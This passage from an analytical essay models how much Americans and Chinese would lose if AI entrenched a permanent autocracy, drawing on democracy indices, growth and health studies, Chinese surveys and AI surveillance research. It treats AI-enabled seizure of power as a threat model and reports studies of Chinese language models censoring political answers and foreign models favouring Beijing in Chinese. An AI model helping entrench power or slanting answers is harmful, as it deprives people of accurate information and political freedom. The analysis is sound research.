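Critics suspect that some of the decline arises because experts have become gloomier or apply stricter standards than they once did. *Global Challenges to Democracy* calls this possibility "time-varying coder bias". The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that indicators requiring little judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, show little democratic decline worldwide.

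There is some evidence that experts are too pessimistic about American democracy. V-Dem's experts rated the United States in 2020 as more polarised than Germany in 1932 or Rwanda in 1994, a result that Treisman finds puzzling. Bright Line Watch's experts have a record of being too pessimistic about future events. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* reports that their ratings also fell in early 2026 after the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. However, the experts may have been reacting to how the president used his powers.

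V-Dem's researchers reply that the supposedly objective indicators miss the usual modern method, in which an elected leader keeps holding elections but makes them hard to lose. If general gloom explained the decline, all scores should also have fallen by similar amounts, but the score for Congress fell about four times as far as the score for the courts. Bright Line Watch's experts also raised their average rating by 7 points in 15 months under the same president. Many of the underlying events are documented. For example, Trump dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies and pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Bias may exaggerate the decline, but it can't easily explain all of it.

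### The elections of November 2026

All three assessments predate the midterm elections of 3 November, in which the Democrats won both the House and the Senate (Grossman 2026, *Massive Midterm Rebuke, Still More Democratic Backsliding*). The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted that the usual pattern of midterms would hold, and said in an interview after the vote that she had been too cautious (Sides and Lee 2026, *What the midterm showed about American democracy*). Only one other midterm in over a hundred years has had a higher turnout. Losing candidates conceded, and Trump accepted the results. Republicans in North Carolina had redrawn the state's districts to try to win 11 of its 14 seats, but they spread their voters so thinly that the Democrats appeared to have won 10.

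Others are less reassured. *USA* (2026), published the day before the midterms by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, argued that the conditions for the election were unfair. The Supreme Court had weakened the Voting Rights Act, the federal government had run error-prone checks on voters' citizenship, and armed agents had questioned voters. Brechenmacher (2026), in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, accepts that voters can still hold leaders to account but thinks that the harder work of repairing democracy remains. Grossman expects the backsliding to get worse.

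The election result is strong evidence that Americans can still vote a governing party out of power in Congress. It is weaker evidence that their elections are fair, because a popular enough opposition can win an unfair election, as Hungary's did in April 2026. The result also doesn't restore the independence of agencies or protect the press. But the sharpest fall in V-Dem's scores came from a Republican Congress that had stopped supervising a Republican president, and a Democratic Congress has strong reasons to resume that supervision.

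### How often democracies recover

American prospects look much worse in a 2025 V-Dem policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg than in Treisman's models. Nord and Lindberg counted 99 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. About 80% of them ended in autocracy.

The United States therefore belongs both to the rich, long-established democracies, which have almost never failed, and to the democracies in steep decline, which usually have. Kaufman points out that no other country whose democracy has been in serious danger was nearly as rich, so neither group contains a close match for the United States.

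The 80% figure probably overstates the American risk. V-Dem's data includes a decline only once it is substantial, so the figure leaves out democracies that stopped a decline early. Kaufman (2025) makes the opposite criticism of studies like Treisman's, which count only outright breakdowns and so omit a much larger number of declines that stop short of breakdown. The brief gave the United States as a recent example of a democracy that had declined without breaking down. V-Dem now dates a new American decline from 2024, so a democracy that survives one decline may later enter another.

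Democracy often returns after it breaks down. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) studies what V-Dem now calls U-turns, in which a country moves away from democracy and then moves back soon afterwards for connected reasons. According to the brief, 46% of the 99 declines ended this way after a breakdown. Since 1994, democracy has returned after 54% of breakdowns.

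Countries that recover from democratic decline usually start to do so quickly, on average within about five years of the start of the decline. No democracy that broke down has regained its former level after declining for more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Hungary may be a test of this pattern, since its decline began around 2010 and voters did not remove Viktor Orbán until 2026.

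The counts are generous. Nord (2025) counts 102 U-turns in 198 declines, but this includes countries that were autocracies from the start. V-Dem's current list includes Thailand, which has remained an autocracy throughout its supposed recovery. V-Dem itself describes Benin's U-turn as largely "technical"; the improvement there has been slight, and democracy has not returned.

Recoveries can also be short. Among countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back after 1994, nearly 90% fell below their regained level of democracy within five years. One reason is that repressive laws can stay in force after the government that passed them has left office. Zambia restored democracy by 2022, but V-Dem classed it as an autocracy again in 2025. But a country can slip below its regained level without returning to autocracy, so the share of lasting recoveries is probably below 54% but well above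 10%.

### Why a low score can hide a better future

A country's current score shows how democratic it is now, while the expected-path baseline needs an average over its possible futures. Bright Line Watch's survey illustrates the difference. The experts expected American democracy to score 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it. Suppose the chances of these outcomes are 50%, 10% and 40%. The expected score is then

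0.5 × 72 + 0.1 × 67 + 0.4 × 49 = 62

The expected score is slightly above July's score of 60, even though the experts saw a substantial chance of further decline. If the chance that a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins stays at 10%, the expected score falls below 60 only if a Trump-endorsed Republican has more than a 50% chance of winning.

Two countries with the same score can therefore have very different baselines. A country that fell to 60 over two bad years may still have independent courts, experienced opposition parties and voters who remember better government. Another may have scored 60 for decades, with no particular reason to expect improvement.

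The two-state model misses this because it ignores how long a regime has lasted. A simple repair is to treat a recent breakdown separately. Suppose that a breakdown in the United States would last five years on average before its outcome became clear. In half of cases democracy would return. In the other half the country would become a settled autocracy, with the 1% yearly chance of democratising used in the worked example, and so an average wait of another 100 years. The average spell of autocracy would then last

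5 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 years

instead of 100. With μ at 0.5%, an average spell of democracy lasts 200 years, so the long-run democratic share is 200/255, or 78%, compared with 67% in the original model.

### Ranges for μ and recovery

A defensible long-run range for μ is 0.1% to 1% a year. The lower end is somewhat above Treisman's estimates for Polity and V-Dem, to allow for errors in his models. The upper end would be right if polarisation and weakened institutions have removed much of the protection that a democracy's wealth and age usually give it.

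The risk is probably higher over the next few years. Before the midterms, Bright Line Watch's experts gave, on average, an 8% chance that Americans would be unable to vote their rulers out in 2032, and a 27% chance that elections would be unfair and checks on power weak. The first figure is closer to what this comparison means by autocracy, though many countries with unfair elections would also count as autocracies. If the risk of breakdown is 2% a year for six years, or 11% in total, and 0.3% a year after that, the chance of at least one breakdown within 50 years is 22%. That is the same as with a constant rate of 0.5% a year, which is a reasonable central estimate.

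Plausibly, between 30% and 70% of American democratic breakdowns would reverse quickly, a range that includes V-Dem's figure of 54%. Wealth and long experience of democracy might make recovery more likely in the United States than elsewhere, but many U-turns are short-lived, which is a reason for a lower estimate.

| μ | Chance of a breakdown within 50 years | Long-run democratic share if 30% reverse quickly | If 50% do | If 70% do |
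|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 73% | 78% | 85% |
| 1% | 39% | 57% | 65% | 74% |

The range for μ is wide, but the ranking of the two countries is not very sensitive to it. It is harder to decide whether the United States should still count as a democracy at the start. The next table compares both possibilities with China, using the central values, including a λ of 0.8% for China.

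| Chance of being a democracy | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, if democratic today | 97% | 89% | 84% |
| United States, if democracy has just broken down | 45% | 62% | 70% |
| China | 8% | 29% | 45% |

Even someone who thinks American democracy has already failed should expect the United States to be democratic much more of the time than China. On the frozen baseline, however, the estimated loss depends almost entirely on whether a country is classified as a democracy or an autocracy. With the values from the worked example, reclassifying the United States as an autocracy cuts the loss per American over 50 years from 30 units to 5 (83%) on the frozen baseline, and from 28 units to 18 (38%) on the expected path.

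Even if both countries were already authoritarian, their people could therefore stand to lose different amounts from a permanent AI autocracy. An American autocracy would be new and might well be reversed within a few years, while China's has had 77 years to become entrenched. But if an American autocracy survived its first decade and V-Dem's ten-year pattern holds, its chances of becoming democratic would be much closer to China's.

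## How large are the gaps between democracy, ordinary autocracy and entrenched autocracy?

The transition rates determine how often people in each country would have lived under democracy. The loss also depends on how much a year is worth under democracy (D), ordinary autocracy (A) and entrenched rule (L), which the worked example set at 1, 0.5 and 0.4. If neither country would have changed its regime, the United States has the larger loss only if A − L is less than about a third of D − A. Researchers can study D − A because many countries have been both democracies and autocracies. Nobody has lived under a permanent AI autocracy, so any value for A − L rests on argument and a few loosely similar regimes.

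### Income

In one large dataset, average income per person was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere, but Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that democracy explains hardly any of this fourfold gap. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the effect of democracy itself on income. They compiled data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, covering 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Dictatorships often fall during recessions, so a new democracy tends to start out poor for reasons unrelated to democracy. They dealt with this in three ways. First, they predicted each country's income from its own recent income as well as its regime. Second, they compared countries that democratised with autocracies whose economies had recently followed a similar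 course. Third, they used regional waves of democratisation, because a country is more likely to become a democracy when neighbours with a similar political history do, whatever its own economy is doing.

All three methods put income per person about 20% to 25% higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. But Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies were not appreciably richer after five or six years, and only a little richer after 10 to 15.

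Others have reanalysed the same data and found smaller effects. The first method assumes that worldwide forces such as new technology raise incomes equally everywhere, and that every economy returns to its usual path at the same speed after a shock. Pesaran and Smith (2026) dropped both assumptions in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, and the estimated long-run effect fell from 21% to between 4% and 6%, which is hard to distinguish statistically from zero. Eberhardt (2022) let the effect differ between countries in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* and estimated an average of 10%. He also found that the regional-wave result became statistically insignificant when he left out 3% to 7% of the observations, while his own estimate stayed significant until he had left out at least a third.

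*Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) is more favourable to the original study. It corrected a bias that arises when there are few years of data for each country, and its results matched those of one of Acemoglu's methods. Foreign policy may explain some of the early gain, since countries often change their international alignment when they change regime. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) finds that controlling for alignment lowers the estimated effect of democracy most over the short and medium term, and that a separate effect of democracy emerges more gradually.

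*The Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021) argues that democracy has slowed growth in this century. It compares countries whose colonial history, legal tradition, languages or natural resources made them more or less likely to be democratic today. It estimates that scoring one standard deviation higher on a democracy index reduced growth by about 2 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2019. The United States and China are three standard deviations apart, so by this estimate, democracy accounts for 6 of the roughly 7 points by which China outgrew the United States. That is hard to believe, because China started much poorer and had far more room to catch up. Narita and Sudo report that controlling for initial income makes little difference, but they accept that none of their historical measures is ideal. A colonial past can affect growth in many ways other than through democracy. The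 studies that compare each country with its own past are more convincing.

A long-run gain of 5% to 20% is therefore a reasonable range. China's gain might be near the top if its rulers let democracy in by mistake, because Eberhardt found larger gains in such cases. Treisman thinks this is the most common route to democracy. But a newly democratic China would not be governed like Denmark. Acemoglu and colleagues note that democratisation would not turn North Korea into South Korea. It would bring the country closer to the average electoral democracy. Electoral democracies, which include Indonesia and Nepal, often struggle with corruption and weak administration. D may therefore be somewhat lower for a future democratic China than for the United States today.

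### Health, famine and violence

Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019), in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, studied 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 and stayed democratic. For each, they built a comparison country, a weighted mix of 55 lasting autocracies with similar income, schooling, urbanisation and child mortality. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15 was 3% higher in the new democracies. If a 15-year-old could otherwise expect to live another 60 years, that is almost two extra years.

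Elections seem to be the part of democracy that matters most for health. When Bollyky and colleagues removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy, the link between democracy and deaths from injuries and chronic disease disappeared. They suggest that foreign donors often pay for vaccines and HIV treatment in autocracies, while treating heart disease requires a health system that governments must fund themselves, and elected governments have more reason to do so. But an autocracy can also decide to spend the money. From 1980 to 2000, Chinese life expectancy was lower than expected for the country's level of development, but it later improved as the government spent more on health.

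The evidence on children is less useful here. Hoops, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Democracy Matters for Child Health*, found that a 10-point improvement on a 100-point rights scale was associated with 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 girls under five. The association was weaker in rich countries and after 2000, and far fewer than 20 in 1,000 children in China and the United States now die before they are five. Losing democracy may also harm health care. *Interdependent Determinants of Health and Death?* cites research in which countries that became more autocratic made less progress in extending health coverage, and their citizens paid more for care out of pocket.

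*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* compared all deaths with the number expected in normal times and found that better democracies had lower excess death rates. Reported deaths suggest the opposite. Narita and Sudo found that each additional standard deviation of democracy went with 350 more reported deaths per million people in 2020, but reported deaths depend on how thoroughly and honestly a government counts.

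Averages over a few decades can miss rare disasters. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because voters and journalists would punish a government that ignored one. China's Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to rapidly industrialise the country and collectivise its farms, caused a famine from 1959 to 1961 that killed perhaps 30 million people (estimates run from about 15 million to more than 40 million). If each victim lost 40 years of life, the total loss was 1.2 billion person-years, or about 1.5% of all the years lived in the People's Republic since 1949. More recent evidence is thinner, but *Power in Global Health* describes research across 102 countries that links democracy with lower mortality, and links effective government and control of corruption with fewer famine deaths.

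Democracy also makes mass killing by the state less likely. 80,000 Hours argues that a small group of extremists can rarely commit atrocities against its own people if it needs broad public support to govern. The Khmer Rouge needed no such support in Cambodia, and they murdered a quarter of the population. USAID, the former American aid agency, similarly held that accountable democratic institutions lower the risk of violent conflict at home. But this protection mainly covers people who count as citizens. Elected American governments upheld slavery and drove Native Americans from their land.

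### What income and health add up to

These findings suggest a much smaller D − A than the 0.5 in the worked example. If doubling people's income raises the value of a year by 0.1, an income gain of 5% to 20% is worth between 0.01 and 0.03. A 3% longer adult life adds about 0.03, and avoiding one disaster on the scale of the Great Leap Forward every 77 years adds 0.015. The total is between 0.05 and 0.07.

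With a D − A of 0.06, the United States comes first on the frozen baseline only if A − L is below 0.02, meaning that an entrenched regime is less than 2% worse to live under than ordinary autocracy. Otherwise China comes first. Anyone who ranks the United States first because Americans have much more to lose must therefore be counting something other than income and health.

Income and mortality figures leave out some of the ways autocracy can directly affect daily life. People may fear arrest, avoid certain subjects with colleagues or give up a religion. One way to find out how much they mind these things is to ask them.

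### What Chinese citizens think of their government

In surveys, almost all Chinese citizens say they support the central government. The World Values Survey of 2018 found that 94.6% trusted it, and a Harvard study of more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016 found that satisfaction had risen. However, The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* gives several reasons why such figures might not reflect the government's performance.

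People may be afraid to criticise the government to a stranger, so researchers test for this with list experiments. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) asked one group of people how many of four things they trusted: their neighbours, their schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. Another group saw the same list with the central government added. Nobody had to say which items they trusted. If the first group trusted 2 items on average and the second 2.8, about 80% of people must trust the government.

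The actual figure was 76.7%, compared with 90.4% when Nicholson and Huang asked directly. For local government, the figures were 67% and 72.3%. Earlier list experiments on national leaders or the central government found gaps of 4, 25 and 28 percentage points. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects results from several such studies, which mostly put support for national leaders or the central government between about 62% and 77%.

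Fear is probably not the only reason for the gap. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than people who don't. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) mentions experiments in which Chinese respondents' answers were no more politically correct after they heard that a survey had links to the Communist Party. But a list offers little reassurance to someone who suspects that the state is watching the whole survey, so true support could be lower still.

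Most Chinese citizens probably trust their central government, but that doesn't mean they want it to rule forever. Nicholson and Huang ran their survey in the spring of 2018, just after China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. Among people who gave an opinion, 59.6% said they supported the change, while the list experiment implied that only about 37% did, with a margin of error that includes a small majority. Still, this question came closest to asking about entrenchment, and people overstated their support for the change more than their support for either level of government.

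Approval also depends on what people know. Censorship hides failures, and people who have never voted may not miss voting. If we take the surveys at face value and conclude that life under the Party is good, A might be 0.8 instead of 0.5. That would narrow D − A and weaken the case for putting the United States first, but it would also mean that Chinese people have more to lose under a harsher regime. The surveys would show that entrenchment is harmless only if an entrenched Party kept governing as well as people think it does now.

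### Self-government for its own sake

Some philosophers think that having a say in government is valuable whether or not it makes anyone richer or healthier. Philip Pettit has defended the republican view that freedom means nobody has arbitrary power over you. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably but is still unfree, because the master could end that comfort at any time. Others value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, with no class of people entitled to command the rest.

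Critics reply that political institutions are tools to be judged by their results, and that one vote among 150 million gives an American almost no control over anything. Republican theorists answer that voters together can remove a government, so nobody in it can safely treat them as subjects. A little evidence also suggests that people enjoy taking part. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that residents of Swiss cantons where citizens vote directly on more issues were more satisfied with their lives, and that the difference was smaller among foreigners, who could not vote.

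One way to estimate the value of self-government is to ask how many years of life people would give up for it. If A is 0.5, 40 years as a citizen of a democracy are as good as 80 years as the subject of an autocracy. Many people who love democracy would hesitate to give up half their lives for it. If A is 0.8, 64 years in a democracy are as good as 80 in an autocracy, which seems more plausible. This test doesn't capture the view that ruling people without their consent is unjust even if it makes their lives no worse. But it suggests that the 0.5 in the worked example is near the top of a reasonable range for D − A, and that 0.06 is near the bottom.

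Valuing self-government can widen A − L as well as D − A. Chinese citizens have some influence now, since local protests sometimes win concessions and leaders worry about unrest, and entrenchment could remove it completely. Suppose political freedom were all that mattered and nobody had any under entrenched rule. The United States would then come first on the frozen baseline only if Chinese citizens now had less than 24% as much political freedom as Americans. Freedom House's scores of 9 for China and 81 for the United States give a ratio of 11%. A rating scale doesn't measure value, but someone who thinks these scores are roughly proportional to what people have to lose can consistently put the United States first.

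### Would entrenched rule be harsher or milder?

The main reason to expect harsher rule is that the rulers would no longer need their people. Even a selfish government now has reasons to keep its citizens healthy and educated, because such people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, as 80,000 Hours notes. The economist Mancur Olson compared a secure dictator to a bandit who settles in one place. He leaves people enough to produce something he can take next year, whereas a roving bandit takes everything. If AI systems did the producing, the dictator would lose this reason for restraint.

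Oil states are a rough comparison for entrenched autocracy, because their rulers can live on oil revenue instead of taxes. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care, secure jobs and no income tax. Equatorial Guinea's oil once gave it an average income close to that of some European countries, yet most of its people stayed poor. A ruler who doesn't need taxpayers can evidently either provide for the people or neglect them. Kuwait and Qatar treat the migrants who do most of their work much worse than their citizens, which suggests that being needed as a worker doesn't guarantee good treatment. All these rulers still have to worry about coups and uprisings, so the comparison may make entrenched rule look better than it would be.

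An autocracy might be milder if its rulers could not lose power, because they would not need to torture dissidents. This argument assumes that repression is mainly a response to threats. According to the political scientist Christian Davenport, governments nearly always respond to challenges with repression, which he calls a law of "coercive responsiveness". A regime that no challenge could threaten might let people complain, and it could stop violence cheaply with surveillance and machines instead of prisons.

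History gives this argument limited support. China became much less violent after Mao's death, when its leaders were more secure than they had been in the civil war. But Stalin had defeated every organised rival by 1937, and his secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. Under Xi Jinping, the Party has tightened its control although it is richer than ever and faces no organised opposition. None of these cases is a proper test, because a ruler can look secure and still feel threatened, and no past ruler has had good reason to believe that nothing could remove him.

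Rulers also have motives other than fear. 80,000 Hours mentions spite and fanatical ideology, which security would not remove. Even well-meaning rulers can be wrong. If the Romans or the Victorians had made their moral views permanent, people might still be living with slavery or without votes for women.

Abundance would offset less of the loss than it seems, because people would have the same technology without entrenchment, so the values of ordinary autocracy (A) and democracy (D) would rise too. The loss depends on how much of the new wealth the rulers would keep from people who would otherwise have had it, and on any other harm the rulers would do to them.

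Because nobody knows which kind of regime would emerge, L should be an average over the possibilities, and a small chance of atrocity can dominate it. Let zero be the value of a life that is no better than not living at all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that entrenched rule would be like ordinary autocracy, worth 0.5, and a 10% chance of a tyranny so cruel that a year under it is worth −2. Then

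L = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.25

In the worked example, any L below about 0.34 put China first from the first day, and a 7% chance of the cruel regime would be enough to bring L below that level. The value of A should also include the risk of atrocities, since the Great Leap Forward happened under an ordinary autocracy. But Mao's colleagues reined in the policy and, after his death, abandoned his approach. Under an entrenched regime, such a disaster might not be stopped.

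### When the baseline matters most

The next table gives the Chinese loss over a century as a multiple of the American loss, with D at 1, A at 0.5 and the central transition rates from the two previous sections (λ = 0.8% and μ = 0.5%).

| Value of a year under entrenched rule (L) | Frozen baseline | Expected-path baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (milder than ordinary autocracy) | China gains | 0.5 |
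| 0.5 (the same as ordinary autocracy) | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| −2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

When L is close to A, almost everything that Chinese people would lose is the chance of democracy. The frozen baseline excludes that loss, so the choice of baseline determines which country comes first. When L is very low, China comes first by a similar margin under both baselines. A life of torture is so much worse than either a free life or an ordinary unfree one that the difference between those two hardly affects the total. The multiple then approaches 4.1, the ratio of the populations.

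People who expect entrenched rule to resemble the Party's present rule therefore need to settle the argument about baselines before they can rank the two countries, while people who expect a nightmare don't.

### Would it be equally bad in both countries?

So far we have treated L as the same in China and the United States, but the rulers would have come to power in different ways. Anyone ruthless enough to seize power in the United States would have to subdue a population that remembers being free and owns more than one gun per person, so the early years could be violent. The Chinese Communist Party would face no such fight. It also has about 100 million members, and a regime that had to satisfy even a fraction of them would serve more people than one that answered to a few plotters.

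However, some American plotters might believe they were preventing a worse outcome, such as an unsafe race to build AI, and might leave private life mostly alone. They would have grown up in a free society and might keep some of its habits. The Party has long experience of censorship and surveillance, and its treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans shows that L could be far lower for minorities than for the average citizen. The Party's size would also offer little protection if Xi or a successor used AI to make the other members unnecessary. Both countries would then be personal dictatorships, and the differences between them would depend mostly on who the dictators were.

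It is hard to say which regime would be worse, but the effect of a difference is easier to calculate. On the frozen baseline, the American loss in the worked example exceeds the Chinese loss by so little that a slight difference in L could reverse the order. If L were 0.35 in China and 0.4 in the United States, the Chinese loss would be larger. On the expected path, the Chinese loss is already larger, and L would have to be far lower in the United States to change that. With L at 0.4 in China and the central transition rates, the American loss over a century would match the Chinese loss only if L in the United States were about −0.05, meaning that life under the American regime would be slightly worse than no life at all.

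## What if the country would have been locked in anyway?

The estimates of λ and μ come from a period when every ruler depended on other people. Advanced AI could change a country's prospects even if the entrenchment being assessed never happened. It might make an ordinary autocracy harder or easier to remove, which would change λ. Or someone else might use it to take over the country a few years later and make any further change of regime impossible.

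### Does AI already help the Party survive?

The best evidence comes from the facial-recognition software that Chinese police use. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police bought more of it in the quarter after an outbreak of local unrest. Places with more unrest therefore tend to have more software, which makes the software's effect hard to measure. To get around this, the researchers used local weather, such as rain, thunder and wind, which affects whether people in an area protest when there is unrest elsewhere in China. Weather that favoured protest had less effect on unrest where the police already had more software. One standard deviation more software cut the effect by a quarter, and the same increase in software and cameras combined cut it by half. Software bought by other government departments made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just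 reflect more modern local government.

The main estimate's margin of error runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. Beraja and colleagues also say that AI is not yet the main reason for China's political stability. But they found that repression helps to pay for better AI. Firms that won a police contract in an area with recent unrest produced about 49% more software products over the next two years, including some for ordinary businesses.

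*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* reaches a similar result by comparing 136,330 protests with a map of cameras built from 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone reduced protests within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored places, but not in the city as a whole. A likely explanation is that people avoid cameras by protesting somewhere else, while facial recognition lets the police find the organisers before a protest grows.

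Such studies can count only protests that someone manages to report. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* recorded 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent that year, 44% more than in 2024. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* recorded 846 in the second quarter, 45% fewer than a year earlier. Censorship may partly explain the drop. In February the government told social media platforms to remove posts that stir up negative feelings, and Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If places with more facial recognition also censor more, the studies will exaggerate the effect of facial recognition. But censorship is unlikely to explain all of Beraja and colleagues' finding, because they got similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

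Surveillance has not made the Party safe from its people. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts 700 million cameras in the country, one for every two citizens. Yet thousands of people protested against Covid lockdowns in several cities in 2022. Two years later, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling overnight to Kaifeng. The authorities had watched the rides for weeks, but the size of the crowds still shocked them. China's police robots can identify suspicious behaviour but are not allowed to arrest anyone. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that the people who make arrests can shirk, defect or disobey. The Party's rule is therefore not permanent as long as it needs these people.

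AI also makes mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that rulers must choose between punishing many innocent people and missing real opponents. Suppose one in 10,000 of China's 1.4 billion people is organising against the Party, and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It will find nearly all of the 140,000 organisers but also flag about 14 million innocent people. Punishing them all might create the opposition the system was supposed to prevent. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that the effect of surveillance on ordinary behaviour may also weaken, because people get used to it and learn what they can get away with.

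### Could AI weaken the Party instead?

China has controlled the internet by blocking websites, filtering searches and monitoring social media. Genetic Literacy Project's *Digital freedom* (2026) argues that chatbots are harder to control because they can spread forbidden ideas in private conversations. Lukianoff and Thierer describe a related argument by Cameron Berg, who runs an AI research nonprofit and thinks that good AI encourages people to test claims and notice contradictions, which the Chinese Communist Party does not want them to do. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Corr (2025) hopes that democracies will use a lead in AI to defeat Chinese censorship, and that better-informed citizens will then bring about democratic reforms. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the essay that inspired the plan, but he is less confident and sees no strong reason to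 think that AI inherently favours democracy.

So far, China's censors have controlled Chinese AI models fairly well. Pan and Xu (*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, which suggests that censorship explains more of it than technical quality does. Foreign models may not be a complete alternative, since Osmonbekov (*'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

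The political scientists Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, whom Truex interviewed in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, both expect AI to help governments and citizens in different ways. Roberts thinks censorship has become easier for now because most people in China rely on a few models that the government can control. But heavy censorship can leave an AI censor with too few examples of what it should remove. Eddie Yang of Purdue University argues that it could then fail in a crisis, when people suddenly start saying things they had kept to themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes research on this "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", which found that AI censors became less accurate as existing repression increased.

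On balance, AI has probably made the Party's rule somewhat more durable. Private access to information gives citizens only limited help, because they still have to act together, and facial recognition makes that more dangerous. But the studies measure local protest, which is only one route to democracy. Most past transitions began with a mistake by the rulers, and better policing doesn't stop leaders from starting a reform or a war that they can't control.

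If AI halved China's λ from the central estimate of 0.8% to 0.4%, the American loss would exceed the Chinese loss for the first 39 years instead of the first 22. AI might also make an American autocracy harder to reverse than past breakdowns of democracy elsewhere. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper and that authoritarian practices are not confined to autocracies.

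### Adding a competing lock-in

A lower λ slows China's path to democracy, but a competing lock-in ends it. Let κ (kappa) be the yearly chance that a country that has escaped one entrenchment falls to another that is equally bad. The chance that its future is still open after t years is e^(−κt). Once the second lock-in arrives, people would be living under L either way, so preventing the first no longer makes any difference. The expected loss from the first entrenchment in year t is therefore the loss in the earlier two-state model multiplied by the chance that the future would still have been open:

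e^(−κt) × [(A − L) + (D − A) × p(t)]

Adding this up over all future years gives the loss per person:

From autocracy: (A − L)/κ + (D − A)λ/(κ(κ + s))

From democracy: (A − L)/κ + (D − A)(λ + κ)/(κ(κ + s))

As before, s is λ + μ. The open period lasts 1/κ years on average. The first term is the extra harshness of entrenched rule during those years. The second is the value of democracy over ordinary autocracy, multiplied by the number of those years the country would have been a democracy. If κ is 10%, the open period lasts ten years on average. China would be a democracy for 0.9 of those years and the United States for 9.6.

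The table uses the main example's values, with λ at 1% and μ at 0.5%.

| κ | Average open period | Loss per person, China | Loss per person, United States | Total loss, China (billions) | Total loss, United States (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 30.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 17.0 |
| 2% | 50 years | 12.1 | 26.4 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| 5% | 20 years | 3.5 | 11.2 | 4.95 | 3.82 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.4 | 5.8 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
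| 20% | 5 years | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2 years | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

κ works like the discount rate in the earlier model, so China's loss is again larger until it reaches about 11% a year, and the American loss is larger above that. China needs time to become a democracy, and a high κ leaves it very little. If the country will be locked in within a few years anyway, its people can lose hardly anything except those few years under the present regime. The expected-path baseline then gives almost the same ranking as the frozen baseline.

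The threshold depends on the other inputs. It falls to about 9% when λ is 0.8%, and ranges from about 3% to 21% across the plausible values of λ (0.2% to 2%). If L is below about 0.34, China's loss is larger from the first day, so China comes first at every κ.

A constant yearly chance also leaves some possibility of a long open period, during which the Chinese loss would build up. If the second lock-in were instead certain on a known date, the American loss would be larger whenever that date was less than about 18 years away.

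### What if AI froze every regime in place?

The second lock-in might not be equally bad. Democracies might use AI to make coups practically impossible, and autocracies might use it to make revolts practically impossible, so each country would keep whatever regime it had when the technology matured. If this has a 5% chance of happening each year, the United States would have a 92% chance of being a democracy when its regime was locked in, and China would have a 15% chance.

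With an earlier entrenchment, a country loses 0.6 units per person every year after the freeze if it would have frozen as a democracy, and nothing if it would have frozen as an autocracy. The expected yearly loss is 0.19 billion units in the United States and 0.13 billion in China. This loss continues for as long as the regimes last, so over a long enough period it outweighs all losses from before the freeze. In this version of the model, the United States has the larger total loss in the long run if the yearly chance of a freeze is above about 3%.

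A fast arrival of AI therefore strengthens the case for the frozen baseline more than the 11% threshold suggests. But the argument requires AI to make American democracy permanently secure, which is a strong assumption because AI could also help to overthrow it.

### How soon could a second lock-in come?

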